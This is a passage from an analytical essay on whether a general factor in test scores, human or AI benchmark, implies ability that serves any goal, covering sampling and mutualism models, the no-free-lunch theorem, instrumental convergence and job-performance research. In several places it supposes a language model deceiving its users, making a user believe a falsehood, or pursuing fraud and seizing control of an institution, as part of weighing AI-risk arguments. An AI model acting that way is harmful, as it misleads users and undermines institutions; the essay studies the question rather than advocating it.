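The model also makes the expected correlation between two tests equal the product of their loadings. This is the pattern that impressed Spearman most, and his single factor was supposed to explain it. If a test draws a fraction *p* of the elements, its loading is the square root of *p*. A test that uses 81 of 100 elements has a loading of 0.9, one that uses 36 has a loading of 0.6, and their expected correlation is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

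Shalizi built a larger version with eleven tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence battery. Each test used a random selection from 500 shared abilities, plus some abilities of its own, for a total of 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of them contributed to all eleven tests. He gave 1,000 simulated people random levels of every ability and analysed their scores. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and every test had a loading of at least 0.41. That share was higher than the average of 29% over a thousand new versions. Shalizi uses the model to show that the usual signs of a single cause can appear when there are thousands of causes and none dominates. He doesn't propose it as a serious theory of thinking.

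Even two uncorrelated abilities are enough to make every pair of tests correlate positively, as long as every test rewards both abilities to some degree. The blog post *Nuthin' but a 'g' thang* (2013) gives a hypothetical example of two such abilities, in which people can solve most simple problems either by picturing them or by manipulating symbols.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model the elements never affect each other. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) propose that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For instance, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology, and compare a mind to a lake. If some lakes had cleaner water, more fish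 and more plants than others, a factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist wouldn't need to look for a substance that caused all three.

They adapted their growth equation from models of interacting species:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>) + *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(Σ*M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>)/*K*<sub>i</sub>

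Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the current level of ability *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is its growth rate, and *K*<sub>i</sub> is the ceiling it would reach alone, set by resources such as the relevant brain tissue. *M*<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term produces growth that slows near the ceiling, and the second adds the help from the other abilities.

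Growth stops when *x*<sub>i</sub> = *K*<sub>i</sub> + Σ*M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>, so each ability's final level is its own ceiling plus whatever the other abilities add. The main simulation had sixteen abilities with independent ceilings, and every *M* was 0.05. Solving the sixteen equations shows that each ability's final level is proportional to its own ceiling plus one-fifth of the sum of all sixteen ceilings. Because every ability includes that same sum, any two of them correlate at about 0.51. The correlations in the simulation, which had 1,000 people, were close to 0.5.

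Van der Maas and colleagues compared this with a second simulation in which the abilities didn't help each other but their ceilings correlated at 0.5, as they would if one underlying resource affected all of them. The results looked almost the same, and a one-factor model fitted both, with high loadings for all sixteen abilities. The results of the first simulation hardly changed when some of the interactions were negative, so the abilities don't all have to help each other.

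People still differ in the sum of their ceilings, and that sum predicts how well they do overall. But one person may have a high sum because of exceptional memory, another because of language, and a third because they have no weaknesses. No single part of the brain makes all three good at tests.

### A bottleneck that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlapping samples but make the overlap less random. In their process overlap theory, a verbal test draws on verbal processes and a spatial test on spatial ones, but both also need executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many tests need these executive processes, so their scores correlate even when their content differs. Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe the theory as a modern sampling theory and note that it also explains why similar tests cluster together, since they share specific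 processes as well as executive ones.

The theory departs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but strength in verbal processes can't make up for an executive failure. Kovacs and Conway express this with an equation for the probability that a person solves a problem:

*P* = Π 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

The symbol Π denotes the product of the probabilities for each kind of process the problem requires. For each kind, *s* is the sum of the amounts by which the person's levels exceed the problem's difficulty, weighted by how strongly the problem depends on that kind of process.

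Suppose two people have a 0.5 and a 0.9 chance of managing the verbal part of a problem. If both have a 0.95 chance of managing the executive part, their chances of solving the problem are about 0.48 and 0.86, a gap of 38 percentage points. If both have a 0.3 chance of managing the executive part, their chances are 0.15 and 0.27, a gap of 12 points. Weaker executive processes therefore reduce the effect of verbal skill. They reduce the effect of spatial skill in the same way, so different tests should correlate more strongly with one another in a group with weaker executive processes.

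Kovacs and Conway cite several studies that found this pattern, with *g* accounting for more of the variance among people of lower ability. A simple factor model with the same loadings for everyone wouldn't predict it. But van der Maas and colleagues offer another explanation, mutualism, so the pattern doesn't establish that the bottleneck causes it.

### When a one-factor model can fail

Defenders of *g* have a good argument that a general factor is not inevitable. Any set of correlations has a first component, but a model in which one factor explains all of them can be wrong, even when every correlation is positive.

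Any four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If each correlation is the product of two loadings, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same result for all three splits. In Spearman's table, classics, French, English and mathematics give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close. Four of the tests in Shalizi's first random table give 0.13, 0.001 and 0.10, which are not close. All the correlations in that table were positive and one factor accounted for 56% of the variance, but a formal test rejected the one-factor model. If the model had been true, the chance of such a poor fit would have been about 4 in 10<sup>219</sup>.

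A one-factor model can fail in more ways when the battery has more tests. Eleven tests have 55 correlations between them, which the model must reproduce with only eleven loadings. This leaves 44 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which the data could depart from the model.

The results are awkward for defenders of a single factor, though. Shalizi's simulated scores had no general cause, since they came from 2,766 independent abilities, yet they passed the test easily (chi-squared of 38.41 on 44 degrees of freedom). Real intelligence batteries fail it. Shalizi concedes that this failure is a problem for his side too, because it means Thomson's simple model produces data that are tidier than real scores.

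Psychologists responded to these failures with hierarchical models, in which tests reflect group abilities such as verbal and spatial ability, and the group abilities reflect *g*. These models can also be tested. Suppose a verbal test loads 0.8 on verbal ability, a spatial test loads 0.8 on spatial ability, and the two abilities load 0.9 and 0.7 on *g*. The abilities should then correlate 0.63, and the two tests 0.8 × 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.40. Two verbal tests with the same loadings should correlate 0.64. If the verbal and spatial tests correlated 0.6 instead, the model would be wrong.

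The *g* at the top of the hierarchy is harder to test than the group abilities below it. Three group abilities have three correlations, which three loadings on *g* can usually reproduce exactly, so the top level usually fits whatever the correlations are. Four group abilities have six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two constraints that the data could violate. A hierarchical model that fits well may therefore be good evidence for the group abilities but little evidence for *g*.

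Even a full set of successful predictions would not identify the cause. Van der Maas and colleagues divided their sixteen simulated abilities into four groups and made the abilities strengthen each other more within groups than between them. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit the resulting data. A hierarchical model with four group factors and a general factor fit well, even though the simulation contained no general cause. They found that some versions of mutualism are mathematically equivalent to factor models, while others, such as one in which the abilities strengthen each other in a circle, match no factor model. Kovacs and Conway quote a similar result for sampling theories, that there is "no statistical means of distinguishing" them from models with *g*.

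### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations do disagree about what would happen if one part of the system changed while the rest stayed the same.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Effect of improving one part |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Every test depends on one capacity | Improving that capacity raises every score; improving a specific skill raises only the scores that use it |
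| Sampling | Tests share elements | Scores rise only on the tests that use the element |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another develop | The ability itself rises most, and the others follow |
| Process overlap | Many tests need the same executive processes | An executive improvement helps widely; a verbal one helps on verbal tests |

In the main mutualism simulation, raising one ability's ceiling by 1 point would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. In the comparison simulation, where one shared resource explained the correlations, raising one ceiling would not change the other fifteen abilities. An experiment that trained one ability during childhood and followed the others for years could therefore distinguish the two models, which can't be told apart from adult scores alone.

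Brain damage is a crude version of such an experiment. Kovacs and Conway point out that damage in one area can impair spatial ability but leave verbal ability intact, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. They consider this strong evidence that people don't use one general ability for both. But van der Maas and colleagues report that two leading defenders of *g*, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, used specific impairments as an argument against sampling. In Thomson's model, an injury that destroyed ten elements would remove about five of the elements used in each test, so it should affect performance on all of them. Both criticisms are fair against the simplest versions of the two theories, but more elaborate versions can explain specific impairments. A hierarchical model can attribute them to damage to a group ability, as Kovacs and Conway acknowledge, and their own theory can attribute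 them to damage to verbal or spatial processes.

Kovacs and Conway also cite reviews that found that very simple tasks, such as measures of reaction speed, correlate with *g* but not with one another. They take this as a sign that *g* has several independent sources. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest. By their account, such tasks never correlate more than 0.30 with IQ. Even if a single factor were responsible, two tasks with loadings of 0.3 would correlate only 0.09, which many studies could not distinguish from zero.

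*Nuthin' but a 'g' thang* reports the most telling objection to sampling, which comes from a pseudonymous critic of Shalizi. If there were no *g*, the critic argued, psychologists should be able to design uncorrelated mental tests, but they have found this extremely difficult. It should be easy in Thomson's model, because two tests that each used only five of the 100 elements would correlate at about 0.05. Jensen and Eysenck likewise objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*. Shalizi suspects that test designers create the correlations themselves by accepting a new test only if it correlates with the old ones. That may partly explain the correlations, but Kovacs and Conway note that tests of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else) also correlate positively, and nobody selected those for correlating with one another.

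Proponents of process overlap theory can answer the objection by arguing that even narrow tests need executive processes. This is plausible, but it supports much of what a defender of step 2 wanted to show. If a small set of processes limits performance on nearly every test, calling that set one capacity or several makes little practical difference to a forecaster.

### Differences between people and mechanisms inside them

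Even if psychologists agreed that the general factor had a single cause, it still wouldn't follow that the factor is a capacity. Factor analysis describes how people differ from each other, not what goes on inside any of them when they solve a problem.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give the example of John, who has a level of intelligence at which the probability of answering a simple sum correctly is 70%. This could mean that John would get it right 70% of the time, if one could keep asking him and wipe his memory each time. It could also mean that 70% of people at John's level always get it right and the other 30% never do. The usual data look the same either way. Treating the two as equivalent is an extra assumption, which nobody can test because nobody can wipe John's memory.

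A mechanism can also be essential to everyone and contribute nothing to the factor. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle about finding a pattern in coloured triangles, which no one can solve reliably without distinguishing the colours. In a group with normal vision, colour vision explains none of the differences in scores, because everyone has enough of it. In a group with impaired but varying colour vision, it could explain much of the difference in scores on the same puzzle. They add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would have as many cognitive abilities as before but no *g*, because *g* describes differences between people.

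Two abilities can even correlate positively across people but negatively within each person. Suppose Anna studies for 10 hours a week and Ben for 20, and their marks depend only on hours of study. Each divides the time between French and mathematics in a way that varies from week to week but averages half and half over the year. Ben's average marks are higher in both subjects. In a whole class of such pupils with different study times, average marks in French and mathematics would correlate perfectly, and the general factor would be total study time. But every extra hour Anna spends on French is an hour less for mathematics, so her two marks have a correlation of −1 from week to week. Although the factor has a real cause, whatever raises Anna's French mark this week will not necessarily raise her mathematics mark.

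The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that this problem affects most of his field. Results from many people at one time carry over to one person across time only under strict conditions, known as ergodicity. He thought psychological data were extremely unlikely to meet them, according to Matilda's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a reference page from Utrecht University. Voelkle et al. (2014) are less pessimistic. They identify common reasons why the two kinds of results differ, including trends over time and differences between subgroups, and show how to account for them so that researchers can look for the parts of the structure that do agree. That still requires testing the same people repeatedly, not just once.

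Borsboom and colleagues allow that differences in a general factor could cause differences in scores between people, as study time does in Anna's class, but they deny that the standard model supports causal claims about an individual. Weinberger objected in 2015 that anything that counts as a cause must act within individuals. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), a comment on his paper, credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions behind these models. If Weinberger is right, step 2 is harder to establish from correlations, because calling the factor a cause implies a claim about what happens inside each person, which the correlations don't describe.

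### What remains of step 2

A weaker version of step 2 holds. If scores correlate across a large and varied group, and neither chance nor the way the group was selected explains the correlations, then something connects the scores. It might be a single capacity, a pool of shared elements, abilities that strengthen each other, or some mixture of these. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, and in human psychology other evidence hasn't settled the question either.

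A forecaster can predict one test score from others without knowing whether one capacity or a hundred elements produce the correlations between them. If five tests all correlate 0.5 with one another, the total of any four correlates 0.63 with the fifth in either case.

The reason the tests correlate starts to matter when a forecaster predicts performance on a task unlike those in the battery. In Thomson's model, a task that draws all 50 of its elements from the pool correlates 0.71 with a person's total over the pool. If only ten of the 50 come from the pool, the correlation drops to 0.14. A table of benchmark scores can't show how much of what a language model would need to deceive its users comes from the pool that its coding and mathematics tests draw on.

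## Why no general factor can cover every possible goal

A language model that deceives its users may use the same knowledge of people as one that helps them, but for a different goal. According to step 4 of the argument, whatever raises a model's test scores would serve deception, or any other goal, as readily as help. A well-known theorem shows that this can't hold across all possible goals if systems have to discover each goal by trial and error. The theorem rules out much less once someone tells the systems the goal, as a game with two boxes shows.

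### Two boxes and one prize

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and a system may open only one. Each system plays many rounds with the prize on the left and many with it on the right, and gets a separate score for each set. Opening the left box is the best outcome when the prize is on the left and the worst when it is on the right, and the reverse is true of opening the right box. The two scores therefore measure success at opposite goals.

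Suppose the systems have fixed habits and no information about which box holds the prize. A system that opens the left box 80% of the time scores 80% when the prize is on the left and 20% when it is on the right. A system that opens the left box 30% of the time scores 30% and 70%. Each system's two scores add up to 100%, so the scores correlate at −1 across any group of systems with different habits.

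Now suppose a light shows where the prize is, and the systems differ only in how reliably they follow it. A system that follows the light 90% of the time scores 90% on both sides, and one that follows it 60% of the time scores 60% on both. The scores correlate at +1, although the boxes, the prize and the two goals are the same as before. The sign of the correlation depends on which kind of ability varies among the systems.

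Systems in real groups probably differ in both their average score and their lean, which is half the difference between a system's two scores. A system that scores 90% on the left and 70% on the right has an average of 80% and a lean of 10 points. The covariance of the two scores has the same sign as their correlation and equals the variance of the averages minus the variance of the leans. If the averages have three times the variance of the leans, and averages and leans are uncorrelated, the two scores have a correlation of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

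If a test always puts the prize in the left box, it can't show whether a system that scores 90% is following the light to the prize or just opening the left box most of the time.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved something similar for search problems in general. A search method tries options one after another and looks for one with a good value. It can use the values it has already seen to decide what to try next. Wolpert and Macready showed that any two methods have the same average performance over all possible ways of assigning values to the options, under these conditions:

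- The numbers of options and of possible values are finite, as they always are on a digital computer.
- The method learns an option's value only by trying that option.
- Only new tries count, so going back to an old option costs nothing. Computing time doesn't count either.
- Every assignment of values has equal weight in the average.

Performance can be any measure that depends only on the values found, such as the best one so far. The theorem also covers methods that choose at random. It implies that hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring option, is on average no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to the worst.

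Three boxes can each hold a prize or be empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A method opens two boxes and succeeds if it finds at least one prize. The first box it opens holds a prize in four of the eight arrangements, and the second holds a prize in two of the remaining four. Every method therefore succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. A rule such as "if the first box is empty, try the one beside it" can change which two arrangements the method fails on, but not how many.

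### From equal totals to negative covariances

The theorem is about averages, but a few lines of algebra give a result about correlations. Each assignment of values to the options ranks them, so it can represent a goal. Suppose the complete set contains *N* goals, and the search methods in a population don't all have the same scores.

1. Every method has the same total score over the *N* goals, so the variance of the total is zero.
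2. The variance of a total is the sum of the *N* separate variances plus the covariances, with each pair of goals counted twice. That makes *N*(*N* − 1) covariances.
3. So *N* × (mean variance) + *N*(*N* − 1) × (mean covariance) = 0.
4. The mean covariance is therefore −(mean variance)/(*N* − 1).

Under the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorem, every method has the same total score across all possible goals. The average covariance between goals is therefore negative whenever the methods differ on any goal, so the goals can't all correlate positively. Nor can a general factor raise the score on every goal, because a method with more of it would have a higher total. This derivation is an application of the theorem, not a published result. Hernández-Orallo (2018) comes close to it in *I.G.*, a set of research notes on general intelligence, where he observes that every agent would solve the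 same number of tasks under these conditions.

The three-box example confirms the formula. Every method fails when all the boxes are empty, and each also fails on one of the three arrangements with a single prize. If a third of the methods fail on each single-prize arrangement, success on any two of the three correlates at −0.5. The methods do not differ on the other five goals. Over all eight goals, the mean variance is 1/12 and the mean covariance is −1/84, which is −1/12 divided by 7.

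A looser kind of positive manifold, in which nearly all pairs of goals correlate positively, is still possible if the losses fall on a few goals. Scores on 99 out of a hundred goals could rise together if every method that gained a point on each of them lost 99 points on the hundredth.

When there are many goals, the result is also much weaker than it sounds. If all the goals have equal variance, the mean correlation between them is −1/(*N* − 1), which for a million goals is about minus one millionth. A battery of human-chosen tasks can therefore have a strong general factor without violating the theorem. Suppose one method scores 3 points more than another in total on a battery of four tests. It must then score 3 points less in total on all other goals, but if there are a million of them, that averages only three millionths of a point each. Wolpert and Macready note that one method could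 beat another by a lot on some problems and lose only slightly on many more.

The theorem is not a reason to dismiss a general factor in benchmark scores. It shows that any such factor must leave some goals uncovered, but it doesn't identify them, so a harmful goal could be either covered or uncovered.

### Knowing the goal in advance

The light in the two-box game breaks the condition that a method learns values only by trying options. Suppose each goal comes with a complete list of the options and their values. A careful reader of lists would do well on every goal, including the reverse of each one, while a careless reader would do badly on all of them, so scores on different goals would correlate positively over the complete set. Wolpert and Macready's proof excludes methods that use such extra information, such as branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of options by examining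 partial solutions.

People can tell systems most of the goals that matter in arguments about AI risk, or the systems already represent them internally. This makes the theorem a poor objection to step 4 in practice. Still, a known goal can leave a lot to discover. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The distances between the cities fix the length of every route, but reading them doesn't reveal which route is shortest. Wolpert and Macready say that a problem like this can be fully specified and yet unknown in effect. Telling a language model to make a user believe a falsehood poses a similar problem, since the instruction specifies the goal but not which words will achieve it.

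AI contests differ in how much information they give contestants. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) gives two examples. A general game-playing contest supplies each game's rules in a logical language, while a video-game contest gives programs no information before a game starts, although they can simulate moves ahead once it does. The paper analyses the 2015 results of the video-game contest, in which 23 programs played 49 games at five levels each. With each level treated as a task, the mean correlation between the 245 tasks was 0.106, and only 58% of the pairs were positively correlated.

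That is a very weak positive manifold, partly because of the method. On some tasks every program scored zero, which leaves nothing to correlate, so Hernández-Orallo added small random numbers to the scores. The resulting correlations for those tasks were pure noise and pulled the mean towards zero. The results also don't show that the programs' ignorance of the rules kept the correlations low. Showing that would require testing similar programs on the same games with the rules supplied and comparing the results.

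### Realistic goals and their weights

The more common reply to the theorem is that it shouldn't give all possible assignments of values equal weight. Almost all of them are random jumbles, but real problems have structure. Gold deposits cluster, so a prospector who digs near earlier finds does better than one who digs at random. Hernández-Orallo adds that learning works in animals and computers, which would be impossible if the theorem's assumption were true of our world.

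Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face aren't all equally likely, but they argue that a problem's structure helps only if someone knows about it and builds it into the method. They think decades of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods that fit the versions researchers are interested in. Language models could likewise fit the tasks people train them on.

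The value of an action depends on how the world turns actions into outcomes and how the goal ranks those outcomes, two kinds of structure that are easy to conflate. The laws of physics are the same for every goal, so a system that understands them has an advantage at any goal it knows about. But if the system has to discover an arbitrary goal by searching, even a perfect understanding of its world gives it almost no advantage beyond avoiding two routes to the same outcome. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready note still holds when one takes a fixed list of ranks and averages over every way of assigning them to the options.

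Structure in the goal itself makes good solutions easier to find, and that structure often remains when the goal is reversed. If neighbouring spots on a landscape have similar heights, that is as useful for finding the deepest valley as for finding the highest peak. A method that uses this regularity will be good at both tasks if it can be set to go up or down, but only at finding peaks if it can only go up.

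The forum essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* suggests that exploitable structure comes in degrees, so the theorem may still partly constrain real minds. Its evidence is that human brains seem to learn new tasks by growing specialized circuits for them instead of applying one general procedure. The essay is described as exploratory, and a commenter found a gap in the argument, which is that even a highly structured world might reward a collection of unrelated skills. For example, a flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes has a great deal of structure, but exploiting it means finding each spike and dealing with it separately.

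If it is unrealistic to weight all tasks equally, we need another weighting. In the chapter *General Intelligence* of *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) considers two ways to define a most general ability, one based on the set of all possible tasks and the other on a universal *g* factor that relates to every task. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence uses the first approach and gives simpler environments more weight. In his 2018 notes, Hernández-Orallo objects that this gives most of the weight to a few tasks. He prefers to spread the weight evenly over levels of difficulty, and then evenly over the possible solutions at each level.

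Some agents can be better than others overall under either scheme, so general ability makes sense again, but only relative to the chosen weights. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, since a goal that is short to state in one language may be long in another.

### Random programs in 256 worlds

Hernández-Orallo also asked whether a positive manifold among machines is necessary or just happens to hold for the machines people build. In *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* (2016), he removed the human builders. His worlds were rings of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. He used all 256 possible rules as tasks.

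A program occupies one cell at a time, sees the two neighbouring cells, and can move and change the contents of cells. Its reward is higher when there are more 1s around it, and closer cells count for more. Each of 400 randomly generated programs ran under every rule. Of the 32,640 pairs of tasks, 91% correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.146.

Hernández-Orallo attributes this result to the tasks' shared reward, although it looks like weak support for a general ability that emerges even among random programs. All 256 tasks had the same reward, and some programs suited it whatever the rule was. A program that wrote 1s wherever it went would presumably be one of them, like a system that always opens the left box in 256 rooms that all have the prize on the left.

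He then reversed the reward half the time, so the programs sometimes had to surround themselves with 0s. The mean correlation fell to 0.004.

The drop is less informative than it looks. Besides changing the goal in the second run, he also used fewer programs and let them see their rewards. The paper doesn't make clear whether he reversed half of the tasks or half of the trials within each task. Reversing half of the tasks would flip the sign of about half the correlations, bringing the mean near zero even if every program behaved as before. Reversing half of the trials would make each program's gains and losses cancel within a task. Either way, we should expect a mean near zero from programs that mostly can't use their rewards to work out the goal.

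The first run is still the more useful result for step 4. It produced a positive manifold across a complete set of 256 worlds, most likely because of a collection of habits that suited one goal. Correlations across many domains therefore don't establish that the underlying ability serves other goals.

Hernández-Orallo conjectured that the manifold would get stronger as machines became more able and more diverse. Random programs can barely do anything, so their weak correlations are not evidence against this conjecture. He tested it in a 2019 paper on the video-game programs and a version of the cell worlds, and found no clear support.

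### Sub-tasks that many goals share

The best theoretical reason to expect ability to carry over to untested goals is that many goals need the same sub-tasks. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued for one version of this idea, instrumental convergence. Modelling the world and planning help with even more goals than acquiring resources does. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to fill a warehouse with paperclips both need to predict what suppliers will do.

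Defenders of general intelligence add that people tend to underestimate how much tasks have in common. Steering a ship and forging an anvil both require correcting movements as errors happen and building plans out of smaller plans, but an ancient Greek would have seen little connection between them without knowing how the brain works. If such similarities are hard to see until one understands the mechanism, there are probably more of them than people now recognize.

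This is why they compare an AI that is competent only at good ends to one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving any blue car requires coping with unpredictable roads, and red cars are driven on the same roads, so a designer would have to add something to stop the system from driving red cars.

The comparison is persuasive when two goals differ as little as blue and red cars do. How many pairs of goals are that similar is an empirical question, and the same writers admit that there are cases at the other extreme, such as noughts and crosses, which takes no general intelligence to play. Their clearest counterexample uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code and is practically impossible to reverse. Someone picks a long random text, computes its code and asks for the text. A tiny program with the answer stored in it succeeds at once, while an enormously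 intelligent system without the answer may never succeed. This is also a problem for the definition of goal-neutral power, which takes account of each goal's own difficulty, because the difficulty of reversing the code depends partly on what a system already has stored.

We can use the lean from the two-box game to estimate roughly how much two opposite goals must share for success at them to correlate positively. Suppose skill at common sub-tasks accounts for 36% of the variance in systems' success at each of two goals, and nothing else connects the goals. Success at one then correlates 0.36 with success at the other. If the goals are instead opposites, the worst case is that the other 64% consists entirely of leans that help with one goal and hurt equally with its reverse. The correlation is then 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28. In this worst case, the correlation is positive only if skill at common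 sub-tasks accounts for more than half of the variance.

The argument from sub-tasks works best for large, open-ended goals in the ordinary world, where money, time and good predictions nearly always help. Many harmful goals are of this kind, including fraud on a large scale and seizing control of an institution. It covers much less of the following:

- *Small, immediate goals.* Extra resources hardly help anyone to lose a game of noughts and crosses or write one misleading sentence.
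- *Goals that oppose the usual sub-goals.* An agent that wants to own nothing, or to be switched off as soon as possible, has no lasting use for skill at gathering resources, though it may still need to plan.
- *Goals with an unusual last step.* Money can pay for a laboratory, but an agent that wants a particular molecule still has to make it.
- *Arbitrary goals.* Among all possible rankings of outcomes, most have no pattern that a model of the world could help anyone to discover.

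Even for the goals it covers, the argument shows only that a sub-task would be useful, not that a given system can apply its skill at that sub-task to those goals. A satellite navigation system plans routes from a map and takes the destination as an input, so it can use the same map to reach a hospital or an airport. A commuter who has memorized the turns home may get there just as reliably, but can't use those turns to reach the airport. Both have solved the sub-task of finding a route home, so a test consisting only of drives home will give them the same score.

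## What human test scores and comparisons of species show

Human beings are the best-studied case of a general factor. Psychologists have been testing people for more than a century and have followed some of them for decades. People also use their abilities for many different purposes. If the human factor, *g*, turned out to be usable for any goal, that would be some reason to expect the same of a general factor in machines. Most of the human data, however, come from tests and careers in which nearly everyone pursues the same few goals.

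### Similar factors from different batteries

In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores. He found a uniform tendency for the tests to correlate positively, as Strenze (2015) notes in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*. Carroll arranged abilities in a three-layer hierarchy with *g* at the top. Floyd (2013) calls this hierarchy arguably the most widely accepted classification of human cognitive abilities.

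Carroll also warned that a higher-order factor is "'colored' or 'flavored' by its ingredients", meaning the tests and lower-level abilities that go into it. A battery consisting mostly of vocabulary tests would then produce a *g* weighted towards verbal ability. If this effect were strong enough, two very different batteries might produce general factors that were only weakly correlated.

In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this using the scores of 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart, along with some of their relatives and spouses. Everyone had taken three batteries with 42 tests in all. One battery emphasized verbal knowledge and finding rules from examples, another shapes and patterns, and the third was more balanced. No task appeared in more than one battery. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, and a model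 with a single *g* for all 42 tests fitted about as well as one with three.

People's total scores on the three batteries would not correlate that closely. If two batteries had four tests each and every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, the two totals would correlate at 0.8. Factor analysis leaves out the part of each score that is specific to one test, so the factors can correlate perfectly even when the totals don't.

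A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), compared the general factors from five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen of similar ages. The batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except when one of them came from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern puzzles. The lowest correlation was 0.77, or 59% shared variance. In *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?* (2013), Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues compared children's tests and found three correlations above 0.95, one of 0.92 and one of 0.89.

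These results show that any large and varied battery of tests gives nearly the same *g*, though a narrow battery may not. They rule out *g* being a by-product of one publisher's choice of tests.

A correlation near 1 between the general factors of two test batteries doesn't establish that the factor is a single capacity (step 2), because Thomson's model of overlapping samples predicts the same result. If each test in both batteries draws on a random half of the same 100 elements, any test in one battery correlates about 0.5 with any test in the other. Each test has a loading of about 0.71 on its own battery's factor. Dividing 0.5 by 0.71 × 0.71 gives a correlation of about 1 between the two factors, although the model has 100 separate elements and no single cause.

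The batteries also all depended on human judgement. Johnson and colleagues dropped a test of aesthetic judgement from one of them because they didn't consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. David Wechsler, who designed the balanced battery, wanted tasks that people wouldn't find tedious or irrelevant. The designers had different theories of the mind, but they all chose tasks that they counted as thinking and gave points for doing them well. None of the 42 tests measures how convincingly someone can fail on purpose. The agreement between batteries is therefore strong evidence about human-chosen tasks but provides very little evidence about step 4.

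*g* also leaves much of the variation in test scores unexplained. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. Squaring and averaging the loadings they report for 42 tests gives a lower figure of 38%, with a range from about 10% for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 72% for working out relationships in a family tree. The researchers add that the remainder isn't just noise, since different test batteries pick up some of the same specific abilities.

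De la Fuente and colleagues found the same pattern in DNA. They estimated how far the same genetic differences were associated with scores on each pair of seven UK Biobank tests, then ran a factor analysis on these genetic correlations. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in the tests, about twice the share of variance in the scores themselves that *g* accounted for. The figure was 95% for one test of executive functioning but only 9% for reaction time. They linked thirty regions of the genome to the factor, though the associations at three of them didn't fit a general effect.

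This looks like stronger evidence of a single cause than anything in the test scores. But mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, could also explain it. A gene that improved only memory would be associated with every ability that a good memory helps to develop.

### Job performance and the dispute over corrections

Test scores also predict how well people do outside of tests. In the best-known estimate, published in 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Thousands of later papers cited their summary, which made ability look like the standout predictor employers could use.

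Schmidt and Hunter reached the figure of 0.51 by correcting the observed correlation upwards for two problems, and one of those corrections is now in dispute.

- *Measurement error.* Ratings of job performance are unreliable, and this weakens their correlation with anything else.
- *Range restriction.* Researchers can only measure the performance of people who got the job. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the employees' scores are much less spread out than the applicants' were, and the test appears to predict less than it would among all applicants.

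Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists, themselves included, had been overcorrecting for range restriction. In the example of the firm that hires the top half, the standard deviation of scores falls to 60% of its original size, and the correction raises a weak correlation by about two-thirds. Most studies instead test existing employees whom the firm chose in some other way, such as by interview. The test scores then lose spread only to the extent that they correlate with whatever the firm used to choose people.

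Sackett and colleagues found no selection method that correlated with ability much above 0.5. If a firm uses a method with a correlation of 0.5 or less and hires at least one applicant in ten, the standard deviation of ability among those hired is 90% or more of that among all applicants. Correcting for this narrower range should then raise the observed correlation between test scores and job performance by around 10% at most. Earlier analysts had calculated the average correction from studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the studies, about 80% of which tested current employees.

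In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare their revised estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance, 0.31, with the older estimate of 0.51. Most of the data behind the older estimate are more than fifty years old, so *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers only studies from this century. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

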